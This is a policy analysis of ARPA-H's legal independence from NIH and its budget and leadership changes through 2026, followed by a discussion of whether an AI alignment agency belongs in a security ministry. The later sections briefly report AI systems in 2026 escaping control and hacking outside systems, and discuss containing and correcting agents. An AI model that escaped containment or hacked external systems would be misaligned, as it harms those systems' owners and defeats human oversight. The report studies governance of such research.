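Both bills required a separate budget request for ARPA-H. This would have shown Congress how much each agency was asking for, but members could still have funded one by giving less to the other. Moving ARPA-H between NIH and HHS would not have changed who made that choice, because the same House subcommittee handled both budgets. The March 2022 law created ARPA-H and also increased NIH's funding, according to BioCentury's *Congress creates ARPA-H, increases NIH funding* (2022), though NIH might have received a larger increase if ARPA-H had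 not existed.

### The missing example of HSARPA

Nobody in the public debate seems to have cited HSARPA as a warning. Speakers in the House debate held up DARPA as the model and did not mention HSARPA. Neither did Lander and colleagues or Sampat and Cook-Deegan, and it does not appear in the arguments that Politico and STAT reported. Somebody may have raised it at a hearing or in private. The one clear reference to an ARPA for homeland security was favourable. Upworthy Science's *Medical Breakthroughs Set to be Fast-Tracked by Innovative New Health Agency* said that people had applied DARPA's concept to energy and homeland security "with promising results".

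It is surprising that the critics did not cite HSARPA, because they needed an example of an ARPA that its parent had weakened, and Bonvillian had published his account of HSARPA's troubles in 2019. The example would have been most useful against the Senate bill, because HSARPA's director had also reported to the head of a larger research organisation, and successive heads had repeatedly changed the agency's role.

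HSARPA's history would have given less support to their claim about culture, because the pressure on HSARPA came largely from working units that wanted equipment, and NIH has nothing quite like them. That history would have shifted the argument towards more practical questions, such as who controlled ARPA-H's money and whether its director could start a programme without anyone else's approval.

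## What did the ARPA-H law settle, and has it held?

The law that Congress passed in December 2022 made ARPA-H legally part of NIH and gave it several protections against NIH's control and habits. As far as an outsider can tell, those protections have worked. But the law left ARPA-H open to pressure from the health secretary and the President, and since 2025 most of the visible pressure has come from them. Congress has resisted some of it, mainly by keeping the agency's budget at $1.5 billion.

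The law kept Becerra's arrangement and added protections from both rival bills. It took the bar on recent NIH employees from the Senate bill and the director's right to testify without clearance from the House bill. Congress kept the right to testify despite the White House budget office's objection.

### The safeguards

The table lists the main provisions, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, with the risk each one addresses and the people whose power it limits.

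| Provision | Risk it addresses | Whose power it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home inside NIH | A slow start, and research that duplicates NIH's | Nobody's |
| A director whom the President appoints and who answers to the health secretary | NIH's director overruling ARPA-H's | NIH's director |
| No offices on NIH's existing campuses | Staff picking up NIH's habits from colleagues | NIH and ARPA-H |
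| No staff who worked for NIH in the past three years, with exceptions | Recruits bringing NIH's habits with them | ARPA-H's own director |
| Exemption from NIH peer review | Committees rejecting risky projects | NIH's reviewers |
| A budget request that proposes a separate appropriation from NIH's accounts | ARPA-H's money disappearing into NIH's | NIH and budget officials |
| Freedom to testify without clearance | Superiors silencing the director | The secretary and the White House |

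The right to testify is ARPA-H's only protection from the people its director works for, and it is a modest one. A director can tell Congress that a budget cut is a mistake, if they make clear that the view is their own, but the President can then dismiss them.

The director's four-year term, which the President can renew once, offers less protection than it appears to, because the law does not limit the President's reasons for removing a director. American courts have generally treated a fixed term without such a limit as the longest an official may serve, not as a guarantee of serving that long. The law also does not require the Senate to approve the director, although the next section of the Code requires this for the head of the federal mental health agency. A president can therefore fill the post quickly, but does not have to convince senators that the new director will keep ARPA-H independent.

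Inside the agency, ARPA-H's director has the authority that HSARPA's director lacked. The director approves programmes and can restructure or end any that are not achieving their goals. Programme managers serve three-year terms, renewable once. They set each programme's milestones with the director and choose the projects "on the basis of merit". They must review each project within 18 months of the award and before paying out more money. To use an "other transaction", a manager must explain in writing why the project needs one, get the director's approval and report on it every year. This is more paperwork than is ideal for an ARPA, but the decision stays inside ARPA-H.

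HHS's transfer order of April 2022 had raised worries by leaving NIH's director with formal power over ARPA-H's money and staff. The December law also gave ARPA-H's own director the power to make awards and to hire scientists outside the civil service rules, at salaries up to the President's.

### Gaps in the protection against NIH

ARPA-H is inside NIH, but the law let the secretary exempt it from NIH policies already in force when the law passed. It required a public notice within 90 days listing the exemptions and the reasons for them. The secretary did not have to grant any exemptions, and the clause does not cover policies that NIH adopted later. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how far ARPA-H was subject to NIH's policies and how much control NIH's director had over ARPA-H's operations.

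The hiring bar is also easy to get around, perhaps sensibly. ARPA-H's director can make an exception for someone "uniquely qualified", and the bar did not apply to people already working at ARPA-H when the law passed. It covers only NIH's own employees. A university scientist who had spent twenty years writing NIH grant applications and sitting on NIH review panels could join without an exception, even though they might have absorbed more of NIH's caution than an NIH accountant. Congress could not have made the bar much wider without excluding much of the field.

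Congress also tried to limit ARPA-H's own bureaucracy. The structure HHS announced in May 2022 had 14 offices. AAMC's *ARPA-H Established within NIH, Acting Deputy Director Named* lists some of them, including offices for health data, for health equity and for equity and inclusion within the agency. The December law allowed no more than eight programme offices, plus any special project offices the director might create, and required at least two-thirds of the programme offices to work only on research and development. The director can hire up to 210 people before having to notify Congress that the agency needs more.

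The budget clause requires any budget request for ARPA-H to propose a separate appropriation. This makes the agency's funding visible but does not guarantee any amount. The law authorised $500 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2028, a third of what Congress gave the agency for 2023.

### The first years under Wegrzyn

Biden chose Renee Wegrzyn as ARPA-H's first director in September 2022. She had worked at biotechnology companies and managed programmes in DARPA's biology office. At a Milken Institute conference that December, she praised NIH's administrative help and described ARPA-H as a start-up that had "really been able to lean on the NIH".

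This supports the administration's argument that NIH would help ARPA-H to start quickly. In early 2023, about a year after it was first funded, ARPA-H was recruiting programme managers and announcing its first funding opportunities. Parikh had warned that a new agency without NIH's help might need two years to sign its first contract. ARPA-H's progress does not prove him right, since nobody knows how fast a separate agency would have moved. Wegrzyn was also speaking publicly about her agency's host, only about three months after her selection and before Congress passed the December law. Her remarks are good evidence that NIH's services were useful at the beginning, but they do not show what would happen if NIH and ARPA-H disagreed.

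Her team also adopted a version of the Heilmeier Catechism, DARPA's list of questions for judging proposed programmes. It kept the questions about how a problem is handled now and what is new in the proposed approach, and added others, such as how the programme would make its results affordable and accessible to everyone. So ARPA-H was copying DARPA's way of working, not NIH's, although its managers would also have to consider patients.

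One possible early failure of the safeguards was in the budget request. ARPA-H's first request, for fiscal year 2024, went to Congress as part of NIH's. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress had intended this and how it might affect ARPA-H's representation at budget hearings. The questions were fair, because a director who appears as one of many NIH officials may have less chance to defend the agency. But ARPA-H also published its own budget justification that year, and the law requires a separate appropriation, not a separate document. The 2023 money was already in an account under the secretary's office, so NIH's leaders did not control it through their own accounts.

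By 2026 ARPA-H was presenting itself as a separate part of HHS. Its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) names the department and the agency on its cover and describes work that "no other agency in HHS" can do. ARPA-H also lists offices in Washington, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Dallas, which fits the law's requirement for at least three locations away from NIH's campuses.

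### The auditors' reviews

The GAO has published at least two reviews involving ARPA-H since the law passed. Neither was mainly about its independence.

The first looked for duplicate research across HHS, a concern of those who wanted ARPA-H inside NIH. The law had set up a committee for this, with representatives of NIH, the Food and Drug Administration, DARPA and several other agencies. The committee can advise ARPA-H but has no authority over it. GAO's *Actions Needed to Adopt Collaboration Practices to Address Research Duplication* (2024) recommended that ARPA-H finish the committee's charter and define how members would share information. ARPA-H did so by September 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation. The charter suggests that ARPA-H and NIH can coordinate without NIH being in charge, but it does not show how much duplication there was or whether it has stopped.

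The law requires the GAO to repeat this review every four years and to consider whether HHS should merge, reorganise or end any overlapping programmes. That is a reasonable protection for taxpayers, but it also requires auditors to consider regularly whether ARPA-H should continue in its present form.

The second review, GAO's *Strategic Workforce Planning Needed to Address Recruitment and Hiring Challenges at ARPA-H* (2024), found that the agency had 118 staff by late 2024, 66 of them scientific personnel such as programme managers, but no process for planning what staff it would need. GAO recommended, among other things, that ARPA-H check whether its recruitment was working and how often it offered and paid incentives to scientists. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in September 2026.

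This matters because an ARPA depends on finding good programme managers quickly. But the recommendations were for ARPA-H's director, not NIH. ARPA-H had unusual freedom over hiring and pay and had not yet worked out how well it was using that freedom. An agency outside NIH could easily have had the same problem.

A fuller judgement of ARPA-H's research will take longer. Its director has until December 2027 to seek an agreement for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to evaluate whether the agency is meeting its goals. The law does not require the Academies to examine who influenced the agency's choice of programmes.

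### A new director and new priorities

The new Trump administration reportedly dismissed Wegrzyn in February 2025. She would have completed four years in the autumn of 2026. Wikipedia's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* now names Alicia Jackson as director. It is unclear whether the White House or HHS decided to remove Wegrzyn, but NIH's director had no legal power to do so. The rules let the President, rather than NIH, choose ARPA-H's leader.

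There is a case for letting a new president choose a new director. ARPA-H spends public money on subjects its managers choose, without peer review, so elected officials need some way to change its direction. DARPA's directors also change often. A change of director threatens the model if it comes with pressure to fund favoured projects or stop taking risks.

*ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations*, by a lawyer, Chun (2026), gives the fullest account of what came next. In 2025 ARPA-H ended three programmes, on hospital cyber security, AI for medical imaging and preventive care, and in early 2026 it laid off at least 15 employees. Chun writes that the agency at first emphasised cancer and other hard problems that companies would not find profitable, but "pivoted" under Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., towards chronic disease and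 using AI to speed up treatments.

This account is a law firm's briefing for its clients, so it is a fairly weak source for staffing and programme decisions, and it does not identify who made them. ARPA-H's annual report to Congress should be a better source, because it must by law list the projects the agency ended in the previous year and give the reasons.

Without those reasons, the three closures are hard to interpret. ARPAs are supposed to end programmes that are going badly, as HSARPA briefly did under Cohen. The administration wanted more AI and less chronic disease, so it had no obvious political reason to end programmes on AI for medical imaging and preventive care. The programmes may have missed their milestones, or the new leadership may have thought it could pursue the same aims better.

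The layoffs are also ambiguous. They came in the same week that Trump signed the law giving ARPA-H $1.5 billion for 2026, so a sudden lack of money does not explain them. The 15 layoffs would have been roughly one in eight of the approximately 118 staff the agency had in late 2024, but its size may have changed since then. HHS had lost about 18,000 people by the spring of 2026, so the layoffs may have been part of that much larger reduction. ARPA-H's hiring powers may also have made the cuts easier, because its director can remove scientific and professional staff without following the civil service rules.

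There is somewhat better evidence that ARPA-H's priorities now follow the administration's, since some of it comes from the agency itself. Its 2027 budget justification presents its work as part of "the Secretary and President's commitment to Make America Healthy Again", the administration's health policy slogan. In May 2026 Health IT Answers' *The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* described EVIDENT, an ARPA-H initiative on behavioural health, as building on an action by the Trump administration.

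Agencies usually describe their budgets in terms the president will like, so the slogan may be weak evidence of how managers choose projects. ARPA-H also seems to have kept its basic method. Chun still describes programme managers, competitive selection and funding tied to milestones, and the four broad areas of work match those ARPA-H announced under Wegrzyn. One of the programmes Chun highlights, on keeping people healthy as they age, began in December 2024, before the change of administration.

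So far, ARPA-H has changed the subjects it works on more than the kind of agency it is. HSARPA's whole role, by contrast, changed with each new under secretary. ARPA-H's law is much more specific than HSARPA's about what the director and managers do, which may have made a similar change harder. But less than two years had passed between Wegrzyn's removal and November 2026, and HSARPA operated for about three years before its first major reorganisation.

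### The fight over money

The President's request for 2027 would cut ARPA-H's budget by 37 percent, from $1.5 billion to $945 million (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). NIH, which houses ARPA-H, would lose only roughly 11 percent of its budget, or about $5 billion.

This budget request is the clearest case of pressure from above NIH. NIH would have lost about nine times as many dollars as ARPA-H, so it is hard to see the request as a victory for NIH in the competition for money that some of ARPA-H's critics and supporters had worried about. Buntz also notes that the same budget favoured defence, nuclear weapons and AI over civilian science. ARPA-H may have suffered because it worked on health, regardless of its reputation for taking risks.

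ARPA-H supported the request in its budget document, as a president would expect. A director who privately thought $945 million was too little could have used the right to testify without clearance, but that would have meant contradicting the President, who could remove them.

Congress had already protected ARPA-H's budget once. According to *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025), a report by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the administration's proposal for 2026 and approved $1.5 billion, the same as in 2025. The final law, which Trump signed on 3 February 2026, also provided $1.5 billion.

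The separate appropriation probably helped ARPA-H keep its funding, because members of Congress could see its budget and vote to preserve it, whereas HSARPA's supporters could seldom tell how much it was receiving. But Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed cuts to HHS that year, including cuts to NIH, so ARPA-H may have benefited mainly from a general unwillingness to cut health spending. Its appropriation has also stayed at the 2023 level, so inflation has reduced what the money can buy.

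Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a health bill in a strict party-line vote of 34 to 28. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*, reported that about 97 percent of the $48.8 billion would go to NIH. The remaining $1.5 billion or so may be meant for ARPA-H, since it matches the agency's current budget, but the percentage is rounded and Rock-Torcivia does not say where the rest would go.

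The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own text on 16 November. Congress has frozen spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short-term extension into early 2027. The freeze is much better for ARPA-H than the requested cut, but a manager who doesn't know the final amount may still be reluctant to commit to a three-year programme.

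Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so two supporters of ARPA-H who disagreed about where it belonged may now decide its budget. Patty Murray, who co-wrote the 2022 Senate bill that put the agency under NIH's director, is likely to oversee the Senate's appropriations. DeLauro, who wanted it outside NIH, is the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee.

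### The reorganisation of HHS

Kennedy and the White House also tried to reorganize HHS, apparently without moving ARPA-H. They proposed a large new body, the Administration for a Healthy America, that would take in parts of the department that now deal with disease control, health services, and mental health and addiction. Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027* describes this plan in some detail and does not mention ARPA-H.

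Congress declined to fund the new body for 2026, and the administration asked again for 2027. The House committee's bill again rejected the reorganisation, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. In October, Faust wrote in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* (2026) that Congress was clearly going to reject it a second time. He estimated that the original plan would have put $20 billion of programmes under Kennedy's control.

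ARPA-H's legal place within NIH therefore appears unchanged. Congress wrote that place, the director's reporting line and the agency's main powers into law, so a secretary would find ARPA-H harder to move than HSARPA's parent directorate was to reorganise. The secretary could still change much about ARPA-H without moving it, for instance by withdrawing an exemption from an NIH policy or pressing the director to choose different programmes.

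### Would a different home have helped?

The rival plans of 2022 would probably not have protected ARPA-H much better from the events of 2025 and 2026. The House bill would have put the agency outside NIH, but its director would still have answered to the health secretary. The White House could still have asked Congress for a smaller budget.

The Senate bill would have made NIH's director responsible for ARPA-H. That might have given the agency an ally against the secretary, but NIH could not have offered much protection. The administration ended or froze thousands of NIH's own grants, even after Congress had rejected most of the proposed cuts to its budget. An NIH director under such pressure might also have been tempted to save NIH's older programmes at ARPA-H's expense.

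NIH may still have slowed ARPA-H down in ways outsiders cannot see. If a contracting office took two extra months over each agreement, the delay would not make the news, and neither of the GAO's reviews was designed to measure such delays. But nobody has publicly linked Wegrzyn's removal, the programme closures, the layoffs or the proposed budget cut to NIH.

ARPA-H's lack of peer review panels, meant to protect it from NIH's influence, may have made political pressure easier. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees override peer review so that federal grants match the administration's priorities. At NIH, an appointee who wanted to fund a weak project would at least have to overrule a panel of scientists who had scored it badly. At ARPA-H, the appointee would instead have to persuade a programme manager, whom the director can fire, and the President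 can fire the director.

The risk is still hypothetical. The ARPA-H law gives programme managers the job of choosing projects on merit, which might limit what an appointee could legally do. It is also unclear how much of the agency's work the proposed rule would cover. The rule is about grants, and the Congressional Research Service expected ARPA-H to rely mostly on contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions. Congress has blocked the budget office from applying the rule until at least 11 December 2026, but Education Week reported that the Senate's bill did not appear to extend the block.

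## What would an AI alignment agency gain and lose in a security ministry?

A security ministry could probably give an alignment agency computing power, secret information and a user with strong reasons to want AI systems that follow instructions. But it would probably also push the agency towards testing and containing the AI systems the ministry already uses, and away from research on systems that nobody has built. The agency is hypothetical, so the evidence must come from HSARPA, IARPA and the government bodies that already do part of the work.

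### Proposals and their intended homes

Several groups have proposed a large government effort on alignment, but they disagree about where it should go. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is one of the more specific plans. It would put project officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The leading AI companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence, work together on alignment and test their riskiest models in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The foundation suggested spending several billion dollars, with DARPA-style projects as one way to organise the research.

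The Department of Energy is not purely civilian, because it also looks after the country's nuclear weapons. That work has given it long practice at keeping secrets, but it has no army or border force asking it for equipment.

Other proposals focus on the size or purpose of the effort. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary from around the time Trump returned to office, calls for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" to pursue many neglected approaches to alignment at once. It argues that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese-built AI would. That is a reason to treat alignment research as a national security matter, but a civilian agency could still run it.

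AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* includes a plan that would involve the security services no matter which ministry employed the researchers. The US would build a lead of at least a year over its rivals, then use up that lead on alignment research done by AI systems. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, such as Chinese ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* instead proposes spreading research on AI assurance (evidence that a system will behave as it should) across the government. The White House science office and the National Science Foundation would set priorities, and agencies such as DARPA would contribute expertise. This plan would prevent any one minister from redirecting all of the work, but it would also leave no single agency responsible for it.

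The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI centre. So a defence agency already leads some American alignment research, though as one programme among many.

### Where the work sits now

That programme is AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that want to take part, covers three subjects. Interpretability means working out why an AI system behaves as it does, and adversarial robustness means keeping it working under deliberate attack. DARPA defines the third, control, as building systems that reliably carry out what people intend, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. (Alignment researchers often use "control" more narrowly, for preventing harm from a system whose goals may be wrong.)

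AI Forge is worth $40 million, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, which reprints a department press release. Even if DARPA paid all of that in one year, it would be only about 1 percent of the agency's 2021 budget. DARPA also has related projects, including CLARA, which tries to combine machine learning with formal logic so that people can check an AI system's reasoning (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

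The main American body for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is civilian. It belongs to NIST and tests both American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the name changed because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

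In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does the job in addition to his own. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If they are right, CAISSI's legal place in government no longer shows who gives it instructions.

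The UK government also put its AI Security Institute in a civilian ministry, the science and technology department. The institute leads the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million for grants, computing and investment in companies, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK's own ARPA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is spending almost four times as much on a programme called Safeguarded AI.

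| Body or programme | Home | Main work | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US commerce department | Testing AI models | $10 million a year |
| AI Security Institute | UK science and technology department | Testing models and funding research | Six to eight times CAISSI's budget |
| Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | Grants for alignment research | £15 million at launch |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Research on safety guarantees | £59 million |
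| AI Forge | DARPA, with two civilian partners | University research | $40 million |

The range for the AI Security Institute reflects two estimates of its funding, almost six times CAISSI's (Transformer) and about eight times (the Associated Press).

Both testing bodies sit in civilian ministries, but the British one seems to have much more influence. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with finding none, in documents they published with some of their 2026 models. The British body's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Two bodies in two countries are too few to be sure, but a head of government's support may matter more than whether the ministry is civilian.

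The intelligence agencies have so far put more visible effort into using AI than into aligning it. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes the five AI programmes that IARPA released in April 2026, which cover circuit design, satellite images, coded language, working out where a video was filmed, and assessing neurological conditions from video. None of them is about getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals.

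Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence official whose office oversees DARPA. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

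The force's job is to coordinate the government's approach to AI, and it "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Despite its name, it is not an alignment agency. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It matters here because the officials above DARPA and IARPA now help set AI policy for the whole government.

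### The case for a security home

The best argument for putting an alignment agency in a security ministry is that the ministry would need its results. DARPA argues that AI companies neglect some problems because solving them brings no quick profit. A company can sell a coding assistant that occasionally ignores an instruction, but an army needs to be more certain about a system that acts too fast for people to supervise, with lives at stake. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discussed these problems at a workshop in January 2026, and their conclusions helped shape AI Forge. ARPA-E has no comparable group of users in government.

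An alignment agency might also find it easier to grow with a defence label, because the administration's 2027 budget request favoured defence and AI over civilian science. AI Forge alone is worth four times CAISSI's annual budget. If the agency spent as much as Safeguarded AI every year, it would still cost very little compared with DARPA.

A security ministry might not provide steady funding, though. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut the staff of her office, which is IARPA's parent, by nearly half, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025) noted that the office had already lost more than 500 people that year and that Trump had reportedly discussed closing it. The office's security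 role did not protect it, though a large defence ministry would probably be safer.

Large sums are also available outside security ministries. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is more than a hundred times the value of AI Forge.

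Computing power matters because alignment researchers need to test their methods on large models, which few of them can afford to run or are allowed to examine internally. The Foundation for American Innovation gives an example from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 found explanations that covered at least 80 percent of a neuron's behavior for only about 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. The method also needed a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it would not help much with the strongest model available. AI Forge promises university teams access to computing and models at the scale the leading companies use, which most teams could not get alone.

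Secret information would help some kinds of alignment research more than others. A team protecting a model from foreign spies would benefit from knowing how those spies work, but a team studying why models learn the wrong goals would probably gain little. A civilian body can get some of this access too. In 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models in classified settings. Companies often give it versions with some or all safeguards removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests.

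The last advantage is leverage over the companies. In 2026 the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The formal decision came from the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, and CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier. But Transformer reports that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people close to the President.

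A defence secretary or intelligence director might have brought technical advice into that struggle more successfully. But Commerce held the legal power, so moving CAISI's experts to a security ministry would have taken them further from the department that could use it. To force companies to share models, an alignment agency would need a law giving it that power, wherever it sat in government.

Most of these advantages therefore depend on money, laws and access agreements that a government could also give to a civilian agency. Having a user inside the same ministry is harder to reproduce, but it is also the most likely source of trouble.

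### Urgent requests after an incident

During 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, and some AI systems went out of control and hacked outside systems. By November politicians were giving AI safety much more attention, but they had not visibly funded much more research on it. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and in October he set up the Super Intelligence Force. In November CAISSI still had its small budget and no permanent director.

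Some of the new demand is for quick tests. According to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, an order Trump signed earlier in 2026 sets up a clearinghouse for the risks and weaknesses of AI models and asks companies to let the government review new models for up to 30 days before release. That is long enough to look for known dangers, but hardly long enough to develop a new way of finding unknown ones.

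An alignment agency inside a security ministry would be an obvious place to send this work. After a break-in by an AI agent, the minister would want to know whether the ministry's own agents could do the same. The agency's programme managers would be among the few officials able to answer, and it would be strange for them to refuse. Suppose the agency has 20 managers and each incident takes five of them off their programmes for three months. Four incidents in a year would take up a quarter of the managers' time, and an individual manager on a three-year term could lose much more.

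HSARPA's history gives some support to this worry. It started work less than two years after the attacks of September 2001, and its first director thought only about 10 percent of its work was comparable to DARPA's. But the analogy is weaker in one important respect, because HSARPA's urgent tasks often meant deploying known equipment, which taught its managers little about revolutionary technology. An AI agent that escapes from a test would show alignment researchers a real failure of the kind they usually have to imagine. Investigating the escape could be part of the research, at least the first few times.

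In 2017 IARPA's managers worked closely with the intelligence agencies and still proposed their own programmes. But IARPA (2026) presented its five new AI programmes as a way to fill gaps in the agencies' capabilities with work "directly applicable to mission needs". According to Smith, IARPA's current director wants it to be the entry point for the agencies' technology requirements. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) reported that IARPA has also begun a "solutions marketplace" to simplify and speed up the purchase of new technology. These changes don't show that IARPA has given up its older kind of programme, but they suggest that its independence in 2017 depended partly on who was in charge.

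In June, AI Forge's list of questions had five under interpretability, including how to judge scientific work by AI systems that exceed human expertise. A later version, on a site run by GovSignals, has only two, which cover predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them. It also adds a fourth subject, AI assurance. Detecting a failure "early enough to act" is closer to what an operator would ask for after an incident. But the changes could be routine, since DARPA had promised to update the list every six months, and some of the missing questions may have moved to the new heading.

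### Secrecy

Secrecy could weaken an alignment agency by reducing how many people can work for it and how many can use its findings. Clearances slowed hiring at IARPA, even though most of its research was open. Good alignment researchers can usually get another job quickly, and many are citizens of other countries.

Alignment also needs openness because the people who could put a better training method into practice mostly work at private companies, some of which are abroad. When IARPA develops a tool for an intelligence agency, by contrast, its users already have clearances. A classified training method might protect the ministry's own systems while most of the world's AI systems went without it.

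There are still good reasons to keep some results secret. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted researchers to deliberately train models to behave badly, so that they could study how AI might fail. Nobody should publish a working copy of such a model, or perhaps a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a secure system. A security ministry would be good at protecting this material. But it might apply the same rules to everything else, because an official is less likely to get into trouble for keeping a harmless paper secret than for releasing a harmful one.

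AI Forge shows that defence research can be fairly open. DARPA published its research questions, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* invited universities to respond on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. The programme prefers open-source licences for the results, but only American universities could respond to its first request, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, describes itself as an international effort, and its backers include the Canadian AI safety institute.

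Some researchers may avoid an alignment agency in a security ministry even if its work is open. One reader of *AICRAFT*, a call for people to join a DARPA-funded alignment project, objected on moral grounds. The reply was that the project was basic research with no planned application, in the same category as work funded by National Science Foundation grants. That description is fair, but it might not satisfy someone who worries about how the funder will later use the results. One forum exchange cannot show how many people share this objection, but the project shows that a defence agency can fund basic alignment research.

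HSARPA provides almost no evidence about the effects of secrecy. It gained an office for classified projects in 2010, but neither its reviewers nor its former staff seem to have blamed secrecy for its troubles. The most relevant case is CAISSI, which had to stop publishing while it was part of a civilian department. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael on the Super Intelligence Force helps present AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If he is right, placing an alignment agency in a civilian department would give it only limited protection from secrecy, because the White House can treat a subject as secret without moving the people who study it.

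### A minister with more pressing threats

A security minister could underfund alignment research without disliking it. A minister dealing with a war, border security or a terrorist plot will usually put that first, and research that might matter in ten years can always wait until the next budget. HSARPA's officials set its share of the S&T Directorate's money partly by guessing how much the department's components would tolerate.

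Leaders of the US defence department are now openly impatient with slow research. In October 2026 Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, said the department was changing from "solely" a "long-cycle technology developer" into a fast buyer of other people's inventions. He was speaking about a partnership with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies. The partnership aims to get prototypes into battlefield trials within 12 months, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). Dodd does not run DARPA, and the department can buy more commercial technology without doing less research. But his office and DARPA both answer to Under Secretary Emil Michael, and Secretary Hegseth has already ordered an annual review of what DARPA contributes to the military's advantage.

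Alignment research also has a problem that HSARPA did not have, because a ministry that wants to use AI quickly may not want to hear that its AI is unsafe. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton has called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Someone can reasonably hold these views and still want AI systems to be reliable. But the staff of an agency under such a minister would need some courage to report that a promising system should stay in the laboratory for another two years.

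AI Forge shows a hint of this pressure. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page gives the programme's hypothesis that its research can speed up the use of AI by companies and federal agencies. The programme's guide includes the questions of how to contain AI agents "without degrading mission effectiveness" and how to correct them while they are running "without degrading mission performance". Soldiers will switch off a safeguard that gets in their way, so this is a sensible engineering goal. But making it a condition of the research leaves out the possibility that a safe system has to be slower or less useful. HSARPA's managers could disappoint a component by building a poor tunnel detector, but they were never likely to tell the Border Patrol to stop using tunnel detectors. An alignment agency might have to tell its ministry to stop using an AI system.

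A security minister who believed that AI agents were the country's most serious present danger might protect alignment research better than a science minister with less influence. But judging by HSARPA's experience, that protection would last only about as long as the minister stayed in office.

### Is alignment already an urgent security need?

One objection is that this argument treats alignment as remote from the ministry's daily work, as it perhaps was a few years ago. If AI agents are breaking into computers now, a security ministry needs to know how to make them behave as intended, and operational demand would bring money to alignment research instead of crowding it out. Concern about future systems would give the ministry another reason to fund it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* lists loss of human control, the spread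 of weapons of mass destruction and "strategic surprise" among the risks of more capable systems.

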